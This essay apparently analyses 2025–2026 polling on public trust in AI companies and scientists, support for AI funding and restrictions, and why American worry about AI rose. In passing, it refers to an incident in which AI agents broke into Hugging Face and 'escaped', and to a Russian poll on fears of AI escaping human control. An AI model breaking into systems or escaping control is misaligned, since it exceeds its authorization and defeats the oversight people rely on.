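Public belief in the promise of friendly AI depends on trust in the people who make it. In September 2026, 45% of Americans had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had little, according to a Quinnipiac University Poll. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, likewise writes that most voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. People told CBS News that they did not expect companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

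Distrust of AI companies does not seem to have discredited their warnings. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they say so as marketing. People may accept that executives sincerely fear AI and trust them less because they keep building it. Executives' promises that AI will be friendly are harder to believe, because they require people to trust the executives' competence and good intentions as well as their sincerity.

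A non-profit might do better than the AI companies, since people judge it separately from them. Opinions of AI scientists give some indication of how researchers would fare. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a panel representing American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on a combined measure of credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. This was mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, which is a criticism of the scientists' prudence rather than their honesty. A group that presents itself as careful would at least be addressing that criticism.

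Walter and colleagues also examined support for federal research funding. For climate science and science in general, people's political ideology and their opinion of the scientists predicted their support fairly well. For AI, these factors explained less of the variation in support. Improving the image of AI scientists may therefore do less to win public money than it would in other fields. The finding also suggests that opinions on AI funding were less tied to political loyalties, so a good argument might persuade more people. The data predate the party differences of 2026, so this may have changed.

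Americans support AI research more than they support funding it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 61% supported research involving AI, 52% supported industry funding for it, and 46.5% supported federal funding, with 32% against. None of these questions mentioned safety. Someone who opposes spending taxes on making AI more powerful might support spending them on making it controllable, and a funder's reaction to a friendly AI proposal could depend on which of these goals it seems to serve.

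Trust also helps predict who wants restrictions on AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). They separated milder measures, such as slowing AI development, from bans on some kinds of advanced AI. People who saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support both, as were people who trusted the government more. Those who trusted AI companies and AI systems were less likely to support restrictions.

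The link with perceived risk is consistent with the experiments, in which texts about AI's dangers raised support for regulation. The link with trust in government shows a limit to what warnings can do. People who are frightened of AI but think the government is incompetent have less reason to support a law that depends on that government. Explaining how inspectors would check compliance might persuade them more than another description of the danger. But these are correlations in a single survey, and Bullock and colleagues could not show that increasing trust in the government would make people support a ban.

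### What might have changed people's minds

Polls that repeat the same questions over time leave little doubt that Americans have become more worried about AI, but it is much harder to tell why. The share more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in the latest Pew survey that WOWO reports. The share of workers who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete was 27% in 2026, up seven points in a year and nearly double the 2017 level.

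Warnings are one possible cause of this worry. The Politico and CBS News polls took place within a week of Amodei's essay, when extinction was in the headlines, and people tend to give more alarmed answers about something they have just heard of. But the essay appeared only two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so a person worried in mid-September could have been reacting to the break-in, the warnings or both. The warnings might have had much less effect without the break-in.

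The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the shares of people who expected AI to do more harm or more good in their daily lives had changed little since March, which suggests that the summer did not transform opinion across the board. Fear of extinction could still have grown without affecting this answer, because people may see extinction as separate from daily life. But people were already generally pessimistic about AI before the agents escaped, and concerns about jobs, schoolwork or fake videos could all have contributed.

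Using AI regularly might also reassure people. In Chapman's survey, 46% of those who used AI at least once a week were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. But people who dislike AI may avoid it, and Gazzetta rightly warns that the figures show only a correlation. Worry has risen as more people have taken up AI, so if using it does reduce fear, other factors must have outweighed that effect.

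Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе* cites a suggestion by the news site 404 Media that Americans may be gloomy because AI companies' own staff keep telling them the technology could destroy all life. This is plausible for the United States, and anxiety was also high in Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand, where people read much of the same news. It is less likely to explain the result in Egypt. Gallup's researcher, Pablo Diego-Rosell, said nobody could yet explain the pattern.

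A Russian poll contradicts that article's headline, which says that only the West fears AI. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were well founded or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% thought they were well founded and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most worried, with 68% taking the fears seriously, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60. The two polls asked different questions, but age would probably not have opposite effects if the same warnings and the same incident were driving opinion everywhere.

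To separate the causes, pollsters could interview the same people several times and record what they had heard in between. A cheaper method is to take a survey that was already under way when news of the break-in came out and compare the answers given before and after the news. If nothing else important happened that week, the difference would show the effect of the incident before Amodei and others told people what to make of it.
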